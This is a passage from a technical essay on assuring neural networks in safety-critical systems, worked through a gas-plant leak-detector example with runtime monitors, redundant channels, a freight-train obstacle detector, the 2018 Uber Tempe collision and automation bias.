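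Its flights showed that an adapting network could control a real aircraft, but not that the risk would be acceptable in normal service, since the aircraft had a pilot on board and flew over a thinly populated desert. A few successful flights are also far from enough to demonstrate a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Ladkin quotes two NASA researchers who wrote in 2010 that the usual way to verify such controllers was to simulate many randomly chosen conditions. This does not prove anything about the conditions that were not simulated.

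In his 2018 email, Ladkin summed up the lessons of a book on neural networks in aerospace control, edited by a NASA researcher. Networks with fixed weights were a "maybe", if engineers could work out the *Lyapunov functions*. Networks that kept learning in service were a "no", and he saw no prospect in the foreseeable future for those that learned without supervision.

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state x of the aircraft. It is zero in the desired state and positive everywhere else. If engineers can show that

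dV/dt < 0

whenever the aircraft is away from the desired state, then V keeps falling, and the aircraft returns to steady flight after a disturbance. With fixed weights, the controller is one known function, and engineers can look for a V that suits it. If the weights keep changing, they become part of the state. The engineers then have to prove that the aircraft and the weights settle down together, whatever sequence of sensor data the network learns from. Tests before the flight also lose much of their value, because they apply to weights that the aircraft will no longer have.

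*Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (2019), a survey of methods, gives some support for the "maybe". It lists a verification method for one type of network with fixed weights which, according to the survey, US aviation authorities accept as a valid basis for certifying software with such networks. This precedent is limited because the networks use one particular kind of node and the survey gives no failure rate.

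The gas plant's network has fixed weights, so Ladkin's firm "no" does not apply to it. Lyapunov functions are not much help because they concern controllers that continuously steer a system, and this network only decides when to close a valve. Its developer therefore has to rely on the tests, data and proofs described above.

### Accuracy and traceability

For networks that answer queries instead of controlling something, Ladkin suggests assessing accuracy and traceability. A model is accurate to the extent that its answers match the real world. In his view, an adaptive controller has to be accurate on every input within its operating limits, while a model that other software queries has to be accurate only on the queries it receives. The gas plant's controller queries the network only about whether gas is escaping from the pipework in view, so assessing the network's accuracy on that query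 is easier than assessing everything it might have learned.

Ladkin's example of a medical scan shows that accuracy can have two parts. The model has to translate pixels into parts of the body and then identify the areas that look abnormal. In the gas plant, the network would have to find a cloud in the picture and then decide whether it is gas or steam. Engineers cannot check these steps separately if the network goes directly from pixels to "leak". Ladkin says that experience and agreement with expert judgement determine accuracy, so showing that a model meets this criterion again depends on testing. He does not say how accurate a model must be. For the gas plant, the required accuracy comes from the network's share of the risk target.

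Ladkin uses "traceability" to mean a chain of reasoning that justifies an answer, which is different from tracing requirements to code. A heat map does not provide such a chain. The gas plant's developer could come closer by training the network to output the cloud's outline, its apparent source and its growth over several pictures. Engineers could then check whether these details support the network's answer.

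Traceability would help in investigating a missed leak or finding a flaw before installation. It would not protect anyone during a leak, because nobody would ask for the reasons behind a "no leak" result while the valve stayed open. A network therefore has to be accurate to meet the risk target, but it does not have to be traceable.

Ladkin also mentions research showing that some networks make different decisions if they receive the same training data in a different order. The gas plant's developer can check for this by training several networks on reshuffled data and comparing their decisions. Networks that agree could still be wrong, since they could all have learned to recognise the technician. But if they agree about leaks in clear air and disagree about leaks in fog, the training pictures were not enough to establish what a leak in fog looks like, and the developer knows to collect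 more of those.

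## Reducing the risk with monitors, second channels and other protection

Suppose the evidence shows only that the gas plant's network misses fewer than one leak in 25. The network's share of the risk target allows it to miss only one in 1,000, so the owner has to remove it or reduce the risk another way. According to Clause 10 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards printing, a design that stays safe when a component fails is preferable to improving the AI alone. Engineers can put conventional limits on what the network may command, add a monitor that switches to a fallback, or have several channels vote. They can also combine these measures and add barriers that protect people even if the gas keeps flowing.

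### Reaching a safe state in time

These arrangements help only if the equipment can reach a safe state before anyone gets hurt. In the gas plant, the controller has ten seconds from the start of a leak to send the command to the valve. Suppose a monitor needed 20 pictures, at one a second, to detect that dirt covered the lens. It would act too late if a leak began just as the dirt covered the lens, but in time if the leak began an hour later. Such a monitor is therefore useful mainly against problems that exist before a leak starts.

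Moving equipment has less time to spare because it doesn't respond to a command at once. TR 5469 warns that inertia can carry a system into danger even after a backup controller has taken over, so the monitor has to switch while the safe state is still reachable. For example, a car at 45 miles an hour (20 metres a second) that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

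to stop, which it would otherwise cover in about 1.4 seconds. A monitor that reacts one second before a collision can only make the impact slower. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all, so its fallback has to be another controller that can fly it.

### Conventional limits on the network's output

A limiting function, sometimes called a *safety cage*, receives the network's command and a measurement of the equipment's state. It calculates which commands are safe in that state, passes those on, and replaces any others. Ladkin points out that for a learned controller, the safety function has to sit between the controller and the actuators. He supposes that it would take its inputs from the same model of the surroundings as the controller. An error in that model could then affect both, so a separate sensor would be safer.

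Suppose a second network in the gas plant regulates the pressure in a vessel, which must stay below 10 bar. The pressure can rise by 0.5 bar a second, and the inlet valve takes four seconds to close. A limiting function that waited for 10 bar would be too late, because the pressure could reach 12 bar before the valve had closed. It has to act at 8 bar. This fixed limit is safe but restricts the network even when the pressure is rising slowly. A better limit takes the rate of rise r into account:

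p + 4r ≤ 10

where p is the pressure. At 0.1 bar a second, the network could then let the pressure reach 9.6 bar, provided that the pressure doesn't start to rise faster while the valve closes. For more complicated equipment, TR 5469 suggests *barrier functions*, which define a set of states that the equipment cannot leave under conventional control, even in a limited worst case. These sets are usually cautious. If the limits are too tight, the output simply follows the limiter and there is little point in having the network.

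Limits work less well for the network that detects leaks, because "leak" and "no leak" are both permitted results, and a missed leak gives the same output as no leak. A conventional interlock could remove one hazard by stopping the network from reopening the valve until a technician has reset it. But to catch a missed leak, the limiting function would need its own evidence of gas, which would make it a second detector.

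The limiting function also takes on the safety requirement. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, developers can treat a learned component as not safety-related if a sufficiently independent mechanism protects against its errors. That mechanism has to meet the SIL originally assigned to the learned component. This helps if the mechanism is a few lines of conventional code, but if it is another neural network, the developer has the same difficulty as before.

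### Monitors for unfamiliar or doubtful pictures

A monitor can look for signs that the output may be wrong instead of restricting it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of such monitors.

The simplest monitor checks whether the equipment is within its specified operating conditions, often with separate sensors. In the gas plant, one of these could measure visibility. The check is a conventional rule, so engineers can verify it, but it covers only conditions that somebody thought of and can measure.

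The next kind of monitor compares each picture with the training pictures, for example by brightness, colour saturation and the number of edges. It could detect fog that makes the pictures unusually pale, but not a leak that the network misclassifies if the picture looks ordinary by these measures. It also rejects unusual pictures that the network classifies correctly. TR 5469 adds that simple boundaries on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the inputs have many dimensions, as pictures do.

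The third kind uses the network's own outputs or internal values. A monitor might flag any result with a score near the threshold, or record the range of internal values when results are correct and raise an alarm when a value falls outside that range. But classifiers often give wrong results with high confidence. If the gas plant's network gives a leak in fog a score of 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.5, a confidence check will accept the wrong result.

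The controller has to respond when the monitor detects fog. If 5% of leaks happen in fog and leaks are equally likely at any hour, there are about 440 hours of fog a year. Closing the valve whenever the monitor detects fog would stop the plant for about 18 days a year. If the plant keeps running in fog, its other protection has to be good enough without the network.

### How well monitors performed in 2025 and 2026

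Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 computer-generated pictures. With all three monitors, undetected wrong results fell to 10.5% of all pictures, but the monitors also rejected correct results on another 31%. Together, the three caught nearly as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone, so they mostly caught different errors, but their false alarms also accumulated.

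They then altered the pictures to imitate bad weather and camera faults. These results compare the monitor that examines the input with the one that examines the network's internal values. Every figure is a percentage of all pictures:

| | Medium fog | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results without a monitor | 26.1 | 61.6 |
| Wrong results accepted by the input monitor | 6.2 | 0 |
| Correct results rejected by the input monitor | 58.7 | 38.4 |
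| Wrong results accepted by the internal monitor | 20.4 | 48.6 |
| Correct results rejected by the internal monitor | 8.6 | 15.4 |

The input monitor was safe under strong blur because it rejected every picture. The internal monitor rejected far fewer correct results but missed most of the errors, probably because the disturbance that caused the network's errors also affected the values the monitor used. Dario and colleagues conclude that the systems would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

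Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to predict when a detector would miss a person. They scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen picture in which the detector missed someone than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Three methods that look for unfamiliar inputs scored 52% to 54% on ordinary photographs, so unfamiliarity barely helped to predict misses. A monitor trained on examples of the detector's failures scored 92.9%. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network.

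With this monitor set to give false alarms on 5% of good pictures, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted pictures, compared with 64.3% in all pictures. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose less, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of picture, mostly artistic ones such as cartoons and sketches, the average rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. A monitor trained on known failures can be much better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it also gets worse when conditions change.

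A later result is less encouraging. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor on a network that finds road users with a laser scanner. The network missed at least one road user in about 15% of the test scans. The monitor used several scans in a row and scored 70.4%, slightly better than a version that used single scans. The network's own confidence scored below 50%, possibly because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more confident detections. When set to catch 95% of the scans with missed road users, the monitor also raised false alarms on 76% of the others. At 99%, none of the versions could usefully tell the two kinds of scan apart. *TRIM* therefore presents the monitor as a lightweight additional signal and not as a safety mechanism by itself.

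The gas plant would need something close to that 95% setting. If the network missed 4% of leaks, a monitor would have to catch 95% of those missed leaks to bring the figure down to 0.2% without other help. False alarms on even 1% of the camera's pictures would add up to about 315,000 a year. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce that number but delay the response to a real leak.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports much better performance. Its monitor detected 29 of 31 silent failures in 100 difficult scenarios and gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary ones. These samples are small, so at 95% confidence the monitor could still miss up to 19% of failures, and the study's own upper limit on false alarms is 3.6%. Before claiming credit for any monitor, the gas plant's developer would have to measure how many of this network's missed leaks it catches and check whether the valve closes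 in time.

### Adding a conventional gas detector

A second detector is a more promising way to relax the requirement on the network. Suppose the conventional gas detector, which misses 5% of leaks, can also close the valve and fails independently of the network. The network can then miss 4% of leaks and the two together will miss only 0.2%, which meets the limit of 0.002 if the rest of the equipment never fails. To support the 4% figure, which is in the SIL 1 range, at 95% confidence, the developer needs 74 test demands without a failure, compared with 1,497 if the network has to meet the limit alone. At ten staged leaks a day, testing would take eight days instead of five months.

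Now suppose that one cause defeats both devices in 1 demand in 1,000. Steam might hide the gas from the camera and leave water on the detector, or the valve that both devices rely on might stick. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The total becomes:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.002 ≈ 0.003

The plant has 1.5 fatal events in 10,000 years, 50% more than its target of one. If the network missed only 2% of leaks, the total would fall to the target of 0.002 failures per demand, and demonstrating that miss rate would take 149 failure-free tests. But if the common cause occurred in 2 of every 1,000 demands, it would use up the whole target, and no improvement in the network's other results would be enough.

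A second detector does not make the valve more reliable, so the valve still takes up its 0.0007 share of the original budget. If steam also makes both detectors fail in 1 demand in 1,000, only 0.0003 remains for their independent failures, and the network may miss no more than 0.6% of leaks. The owner could fit a second valve in the same pipe, unless dirt in the gas is likely to jam both.

Two devices can also fail together without sharing any parts. Suppose 10% of leaks happen in heavy steam, where the network misses 31% of them and the gas detector misses 41%. In other conditions, each misses 1%. Their overall miss rates are still 0.04 and 0.05, as before. Even if the two fail independently within each condition, the fraction of leaks that both miss is:

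0.1 × 0.31 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.013

That is more than six times the target. The problem arises because the same leaks are hard for both devices to detect, which the two overall miss rates do not show.

### Why the developer has to show independence

The second detector reduces the number of tests from 1,497 to 74 only if the evidence about shared failures comes from an argument about their causes. Testing for these failures directly, by exposing both devices to the same staged leaks, would again take 1,497 tests without a joint failure to show that the devices fail together on less than 0.002 of leaks.

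Morikawa and Matsubara cite the requirement for sufficient independence in Part 2 of IEC 61508. They recommend a *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The analysis has to cover common causes as well as cascading failures, where one device's failure causes the other to fail. In the gas plant, the engineers would examine the power supply, wiring, controller, valve, weather and maintenance. For example, a technician who recalibrates both devices on the same morning could make the same mistake twice.

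There is a good case that the camera and the gas detector are independent, because they respond to different things. Wind can carry gas away from a detector while leaving the plume in view of the camera, and darkness affects the camera but not the detector. Staged leaks are still useful for checking particular suspicions. If the engineers worry about steam, for instance, they can run most of the joint tests in steam rather than wait for it to occur during general testing.

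### Voting between channels

The voting rule determines whether extra channels prevent missed leaks or spurious trips. Suppose several channels each miss 4% of leaks and give 12 false alarms a year, all independently:

| Rule for closing the valve | Leaks missed | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 12 a year |
| Either of two | 0.16% | 24 a year |
| Both of two | 7.8% | Almost none |
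| Any two of three | 0.47% | Almost none |
| Any of three | 0.006% | 36 a year |

Closing the valve when either of two channels reports a leak keeps missed leaks within the 0.2% target, but doubles the number of spurious trips compared with a single channel. Closing it when at least two of three channels report a leak prevents nearly all the spurious trips, but misses more than twice as many leaks as the target allows. Requiring both of two channels to report a leak is less safe than using one channel, so an owner who added channels mainly to keep the plant running could make it less safe.

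### Whether two networks can be independent

The second row of the table would apply to two neural networks if they missed different leaks. To meet the target, the second network has to detect at least 95% of the leaks that the first one misses, and these are likely to be the difficult ones. Networks that share a camera will both miss a plume hidden by fog, and if they were trained on the same pictures, both may have learned to recognise the technician beside the pipe instead of the leak.

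TR 5469 lists ways to make the networks more different. Separate teams can develop them, using different labelling rules and training data. The teams can also define the problem differently. For example, one network might classify whole pictures while the other outlines gas clouds. The networks can run on different hardware and, most usefully for the gas plant, receive data from different kinds of sensor. The report also suggests using simulation to look for common-cause failures, although a simulation can reveal only the causes its designers included.

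Morikawa and Matsubara propose using three or more differently designed networks, each with its own safety mechanisms. They argue by analogy with the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which treats three or more independent hardware faults together as safe. The analogy is weak because hardware faults often arise independently, whereas errors learned from similar data can't be assumed to. In 1993, Butler and Finelli rejected the assumption of independence for separately written programs. Morikawa and Matsubara acknowledge that each network may still need measures against systematic failures at the original SIL.

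A developer could test the claim by collecting leaks that the first network misses and showing them to the second. If the second detected 59 out of 59, this would support a miss rate below 5% on such leaks, at 95% confidence. But if the first network misses 4% of leaks, the developer would have to stage about 1,475 to collect 59 misses, so this again saves almost no testing. Two networks can be safer than one, but without different sensors or a great deal of testing, the developer has little basis for multiplying their miss rates.

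### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this multiplication to freight trains that run on open track with nobody on board. It sets a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, on the grounds that a freight collision endangers few people, and cites two earlier risk analyses. The railway standards do not yet give an official tolerable rate.

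The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor, power supply and wiring. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and takes the shorter distance if the two estimates differ. The voter also reports a fault if the channels disagree for long.

The calculation assumes that an obstacle or a badly degraded picture occurs twice in 24 hours, and that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues cite published results suggesting that neither technology could get below 2%. With these figures, the hazard rate of one module is:

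(2 / 24) × 0.04 × 0.04 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

(The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ at this point, but that doesn't follow from its own inputs.) Extending the calculation to other numbers of channels gives:

| Design | Probability of missing an obstacle | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module with two channels | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
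| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

To meet the SIL 3 target alone, a learned channel could miss only about one obstacle in 830,000, and the best published miss rate was one in 50. A single pair of channels still misses the target by a factor of more than 1,000, and two pairs miss it by a factor of two. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore use three modules of two channels each, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. This design is almost 300 times better than the target.

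That margin depends on the six channels failing independently. If one cause made all of them fail in 2 encounters in a million, the rate would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the design would miss its target. Fog, snow and sandstorms are obvious possible causes. The paper assumes that at least one channel will recognise a featureless or noisy picture and report a fault, which leads to an emergency stop. This is plausible for dense fog, but thinner fog might leave the rails and trees visible and still hide a person further along the track.

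For the remaining errors, Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether the channels are independent. They identify the pixels that were essential to each channel's result and use a χ² test, a standard test for association, to see whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. But the test doesn't measure whether the channels miss the same obstacles. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, and two that rely on different pixels could still both miss a grey object on grey gravel. A test on a realistic number of pictures also could not rule out a common cause that occurs twice in a million encounters.

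They also propose a way to check whether the network misses a whole type of obstacle. They first divide the pictures that it classifies as obstacles into groups, based on how its layers process them. They then draw random pictures from a large collection of obstacles until every group has come up. This is the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many packets someone has to buy to get every coupon. If group i comes up with probability pᵢ, the average number of draws is:

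E(X) = ∫ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx, integrated from x = 0 to infinity

where Π multiplies the terms for all the groups. With 100 equally likely groups, the average is 519 pictures. The testers then add an imaginary group that the network misses, calculate how many more pictures should reveal it, and continue drawing. If nothing turns up, they conclude with a chosen level of confidence that no such group exists.

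This checks the network's known groups systematically, but it doesn't make rare types of obstacle easier to find. If a type has probability p, the probability that none of n drawn pictures shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in ordinary testing. The 4% miss rate in the risk calculation is an assumption, not a result of this method.

The calculation also assumes that developing all the other software to the rules for SIL 4 leaves no systematic faults in it. It covers only missed obstacles and leaves out unnecessary emergency stops, which will be more frequent with six channels that can each stop the train than with one.

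The railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults, so the assessment relies on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, for the trained network's errors. In a longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) confine AI to perception so that developers can certify the rest of the train's control system in the usual way. They limit the speed to 120 kilometres an hour because they found no reliable failure figures for faster trains, and they consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now.

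### Barriers, procedures and the collision in Tempe

The train's speed limit is a simple barrier, since it shortens the stopping distance whatever the network does. In the gas plant, a fence and strict access rules could reduce the probability that an unstopped leak kills someone from 0.5 to 0.05. The detection and shutdown equipment could then have a probability of failure on demand of 0.02 instead of 0.002 without increasing the risk. The fence doesn't depend on the camera, so steam can't make both fail. The access rules are less dependable because they work only while people follow them.

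A 2018 collision shows what can happen when a developer relies on a person and removes other protection. On the evening of 18 March, an automated Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour. The car could have stopped in time if it had begun braking with about a quarter of those 5.6 seconds left.

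According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, not that she would cross in front of the car.

The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay planned braking by one second in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision; otherwise it would sound a warning and slow down gradually. With 1.2 seconds left, the car could no longer have stopped in time, but immediate braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared could have reduced the impact speed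 from 39 to roughly 20 miles an hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

Uber had deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber said the Volvo system was designed for a human driver and was incompatible with its own system at the time, according to Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality* reports that Uber also said it did not enable emergency braking under computer control, in order to reduce erratic behaviour. Both are real engineering problems, but the remaining protection was still inadequate. The NTSB found that deactivating the Volvo functions without fully replacing them "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risk.

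The remaining protection was the operator in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also named Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had earlier removed a second operator from the cars, and rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether the remaining one was paying attention. Prolonged distraction is a typical effect of supervising automation that usually works, so an operator's alertness is a poor basis for a claim about the probability of failure on demand.

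After the collision, Uber made the Volvo warning and braking available while its own system was driving, brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. The equivalent mistake in the gas plant would be to disconnect the gas detector because its spurious trips kept interrupting trials of the camera. The camera pathway would then again have to meet the limit of 0.002 alone, and 74 successful tests would no longer be nearly enough.

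## Taking the network out of the safety pathway

Ladkin's rule also lets a developer remove the network from the safety pathway instead of mitigating its risk. The gas plant's owner could keep the camera and use the network for another job, provided that the argument for tolerable risk no longer depended on the network's output.

| What the owner does with the network | Gas plant example | How it could still affect safety |
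|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out altogether | The conventional gas detector closes the valve | Leftover logic in the controller still waits for its result |
| Lets it run the equipment | A network regulates the gas pressure | Its errors cause more leaks |
| Lets it advise an operator | Its alarm appears on a screen | The operator comes to rely on it |
| Uses it only in development | It suggests where to put gas detectors | Engineers build a bad suggestion into the plant |
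| Isolates it | It sorts video clips for the maintenance team | It shares hardware with the safety function |

For most of these uses, the developer can repeat the risk calculation assuming that the network always gives its most harmful output. If the plant still meets its risk target, the network is outside the safety pathway. A network that regulates pressure cannot pass this check, because its most harmful output would burst the pipes repeatedly. The developer instead has to limit how often the network makes a dangerous error.

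### Replacing the lost risk reduction

Suppose the network's alarm goes to an operator and the conventional detector closes the valve. If the detector's illustrative PFD of 0.05 covers everything from the detector to the valve, the frequency of fatal events is:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025 per year

That is one in 400 years, 25 times the tolerable frequency. The designer has to find the missing factor of 25 somewhere else.

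The operator is an obvious candidate. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British regulator that predates the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to act correctly on demand. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, 0.01 may be achievable. At 0.1, the operator and the detector together would fail on 0.005 of leaks, which is still too many. At 0.01 they might seem to meet the target easily, but the operator can respond only if the network raises the alarm. If the network misses a fraction m of leaks, the requirement is:

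m + (1 − m) × 0.01 ≤ 0.04

m ≤ 0.03

The owner would have to show that the network misses at most 3% of leaks, so the network would be back in the safety pathway. HSE likewise treats an alarm system, including its operator, as safety-related if the owner claims that it fails on less than one demand in ten. In this plant the operator would also be too slow, because the valve must receive its command within ten seconds of a leak starting.

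Adding a second detector of the same kind would not quite reduce the risk enough. Even if the two failed independently, both would miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of leaks. A third would help only if the detectors rarely failed together. If one in 20 of a detector's failures had a cause that defeated all three, such as wind blowing the gas away, they would still miss 0.0025 of leaks from shared causes alone.

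Changing the plant could achieve more. If welded joints eliminated the 0.06 leaks a year that corrosion causes, 0.04 would remain. If a fence and access rules also cut the probability of a death from 0.5 to 0.05, the result would be:

0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0001 per year

The plant would then meet its target exactly, with no credit for the network or the operator, but also with no margin.

### Advice that operators come to rely on

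An advisory network can increase the risk even if the calculation gives it no credit. Suppose the staff walk the pipework every day and tighten loose fittings, which prevents half the leaks that maintenance errors would otherwise cause. If they stop because the screen always shows "no leak", these leaks double from 0.03 to 0.06 a year. Total leaks rise from 0.04 to 0.07 a year, and fatal events become 75% more frequent than the target allows.

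*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, participants used software that warns of prescribing errors. Correct advice reduced errors by 58.8%. But when the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people without the software. The gas plant's operators would be in a similar position whenever the network missed a leak.

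*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports an experiment in which pilots chose an airport for a diversion. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which was running out of capacity. Without AI, one of eight pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic. With each of three versions of the AI, three to six of eight did. With groups this small, only the difference between one and six is hard to attribute to chance.

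Automation bias may be weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence or none. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work. The same could happen with checks on site, because walking along the pipework in the rain takes far more work than looking at a screen.

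The gas plant's owner can check whether operators rely on the network by comparing patrol records from before and after its installation. The owner can also stage leaks that the network does not report, and compare operators who have the screen with those who do not.

An operator might also override the conventional protection because of the network's advice. If the detector closes the valve while the screen shows "no leak", the operator may assume the trip is spurious and reopen it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives a similar example, in which a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because they do not understand why it is going so slowly. In the gas plant, the restart procedure should require a measurement with a handheld detector, whatever the screen shows.

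### A network that runs the equipment

A network that regulates pressure is part of the ordinary control system, but its errors can place demands on the protection. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...* reproduces an IEC summary of the conditions for treating such a control system as not safety-related. The owner has to:

- assume a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour;
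- demonstrate that the system achieves the assumed rate;
- identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes;
- keep it separate from, and independent of, every safety-related system.

Suppose each dangerous error by the pressure network causes a leak. Even at 10⁻⁵ errors per hour, the network would add about 0.088 leaks a year to the original 0.1. If the other figures stayed the same, the permitted PFD of the protection would fall from 0.002 to:

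0.0001 ÷ (0.188 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0011

To demonstrate that error rate with 95% confidence, the owner would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous error, or 34 years at one plant. Only three years without a dangerous error would support a claim of one error a year, but the protection could then fail on no more than about 0.018% of demands. With more than one demand a year, the safety function would also move out of the low-demand category. Removing the network from the safety function therefore lowers the standard of evidence the owner needs about the network, but the owner still needs some.

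The network could also make demands harder to meet. Wiggins and Hume, in *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, advise engineers to consider how quickly and how often an AI system might hand over to the protection, and whether it could overwhelm the protection. The protection on the pressure vessel described earlier acts at 8 bar, which is early enough only if the pressure rises by no more than 0.5 bar a second. If the network made it rise by 1 bar a second, the vessel would reach 12 bar, above its limit of 10, even if the protection worked perfectly. Engineers should therefore design the protection for the fastest rise that the equipment allows, which may be faster than any the old controller caused.

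If the network keeps learning, the frequency of demands can change. Wiggins and Hume point out that the assumptions are therefore valid only for a limited period. The owner can monitor the frequency by recording every demand. With an expected 0.188 leaks a year, the probability of two or more in the same year is less than 2%, so that many would be a good reason to investigate the network.

### Shared hardware and development tools

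The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes four ways to arrange control and safety systems in a process plant. *Air-gapped* systems are physically separate, and *interfaced* systems are separate except for a data link. *Integrated* systems have their own processors but share a communications network and sometimes an engineer's workstation. In a *common* system, the control and safety programs run on the same processor, which makes their independence harder to demonstrate.

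Even a network that only sorts video clips could interfere with the valve if it ran on the safety controller's computer, for instance by using memory the controller needed. The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests isolating such software with a sandbox or a hypervisor, which keeps programs separate on one machine. Engineers can test the separation by overloading, crashing and disconnecting the network while they measure how quickly the valve responds to gas. These tests cover only the faults the engineers think of, so using a separate computer may be cheaper than showing convincingly that a shared one is safe.

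Running the neural network on a separate computer does not remove every connection to the safety function. HSE counts power supplies and other utilities as part of the safety-related system if the safety function needs them. The same technician might maintain both computers, or mistakenly change a safety setting from a shared workstation. The 61508 Association recommends access protection, separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers.

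A network used only during development has no physical connection to the finished plant, but its mistakes can last for decades. If it suggests where to put the gas detectors, engineers can compare its suggestions with a simple wind calculation and then release gas to test the positions. Wiggins and Hume recommend such rough calculations and the use of diverse sources of information. The safety argument then depends on the engineers' checks, but if they accept the positions unchecked, it still depends on the network, even if the network no longer exists.

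### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

In their ESREL conference paper *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that developers often try to make AI safe when they do not need to. To assure the AI itself, developers have to choose simpler techniques, constrain the training or reject outputs that break a monitor's rules, each of which can make the AI less useful. For example, a monitor may reject a command for being unusual, even if it is better than any command a conventional controller would give. Even with these measures, developers may be unable to show that the AI is safe enough.

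Winther and Fredriksen note that people usually want AI for reasons other than safety, such as smoother driving or better control. They prefer a design that keeps the plant's existing controller and its independent safety function. In each control cycle, a monitor checks the state of the plant and selects either the AI or the existing controller. If the AI performs badly, the existing controller takes over, ideally before the safety function has to act. The AI's mistakes then mostly cause interruptions, which Winther and Fredriksen treat as a reliability problem. The AI can also keep learning, because the safety argument does not depend on how it works.

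If the plant has no independent safety function, the monitor and the old controller have to keep it safe. The developer has to show that the monitor switches to the old controller in time, that the old controller can recover from the state the plant is in at that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

This is a good argument for AI that controls equipment, but the claim that safety "will be as before" in the preferred design is too strong. The IET guide warns that AI outside the safety function can increase the number of demands, and with it the risk that the protection responds incorrectly. If the owner relies on the monitor to reduce demands from one a year to one every ten years, the monitor provides a tenfold risk reduction and needs evidence to support that figure.

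Winther and Fredriksen are also too pessimistic about testing. They cite the 1993 papers on the limits of statistical testing, but those papers concern much stricter targets than the gas plant's. If independent protection makes it acceptable for the network to miss 4% of leaks, 74 failure-free tests are enough. Their paper also does not cover the interaction between people and AI, including operators who rely on the AI's advice.

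### The cost of leaving the network out

The argument is weakest where AI is the only practical sensor. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could stay in its lane by following a cable in the road, and avoid collisions by using radar or laser sensors with simple rules. An owner could lay such a cable in a port or a mine, but laying one under every public road would be impractical. They concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving, and that developers are then "stuck" if they cannot assure the AI.

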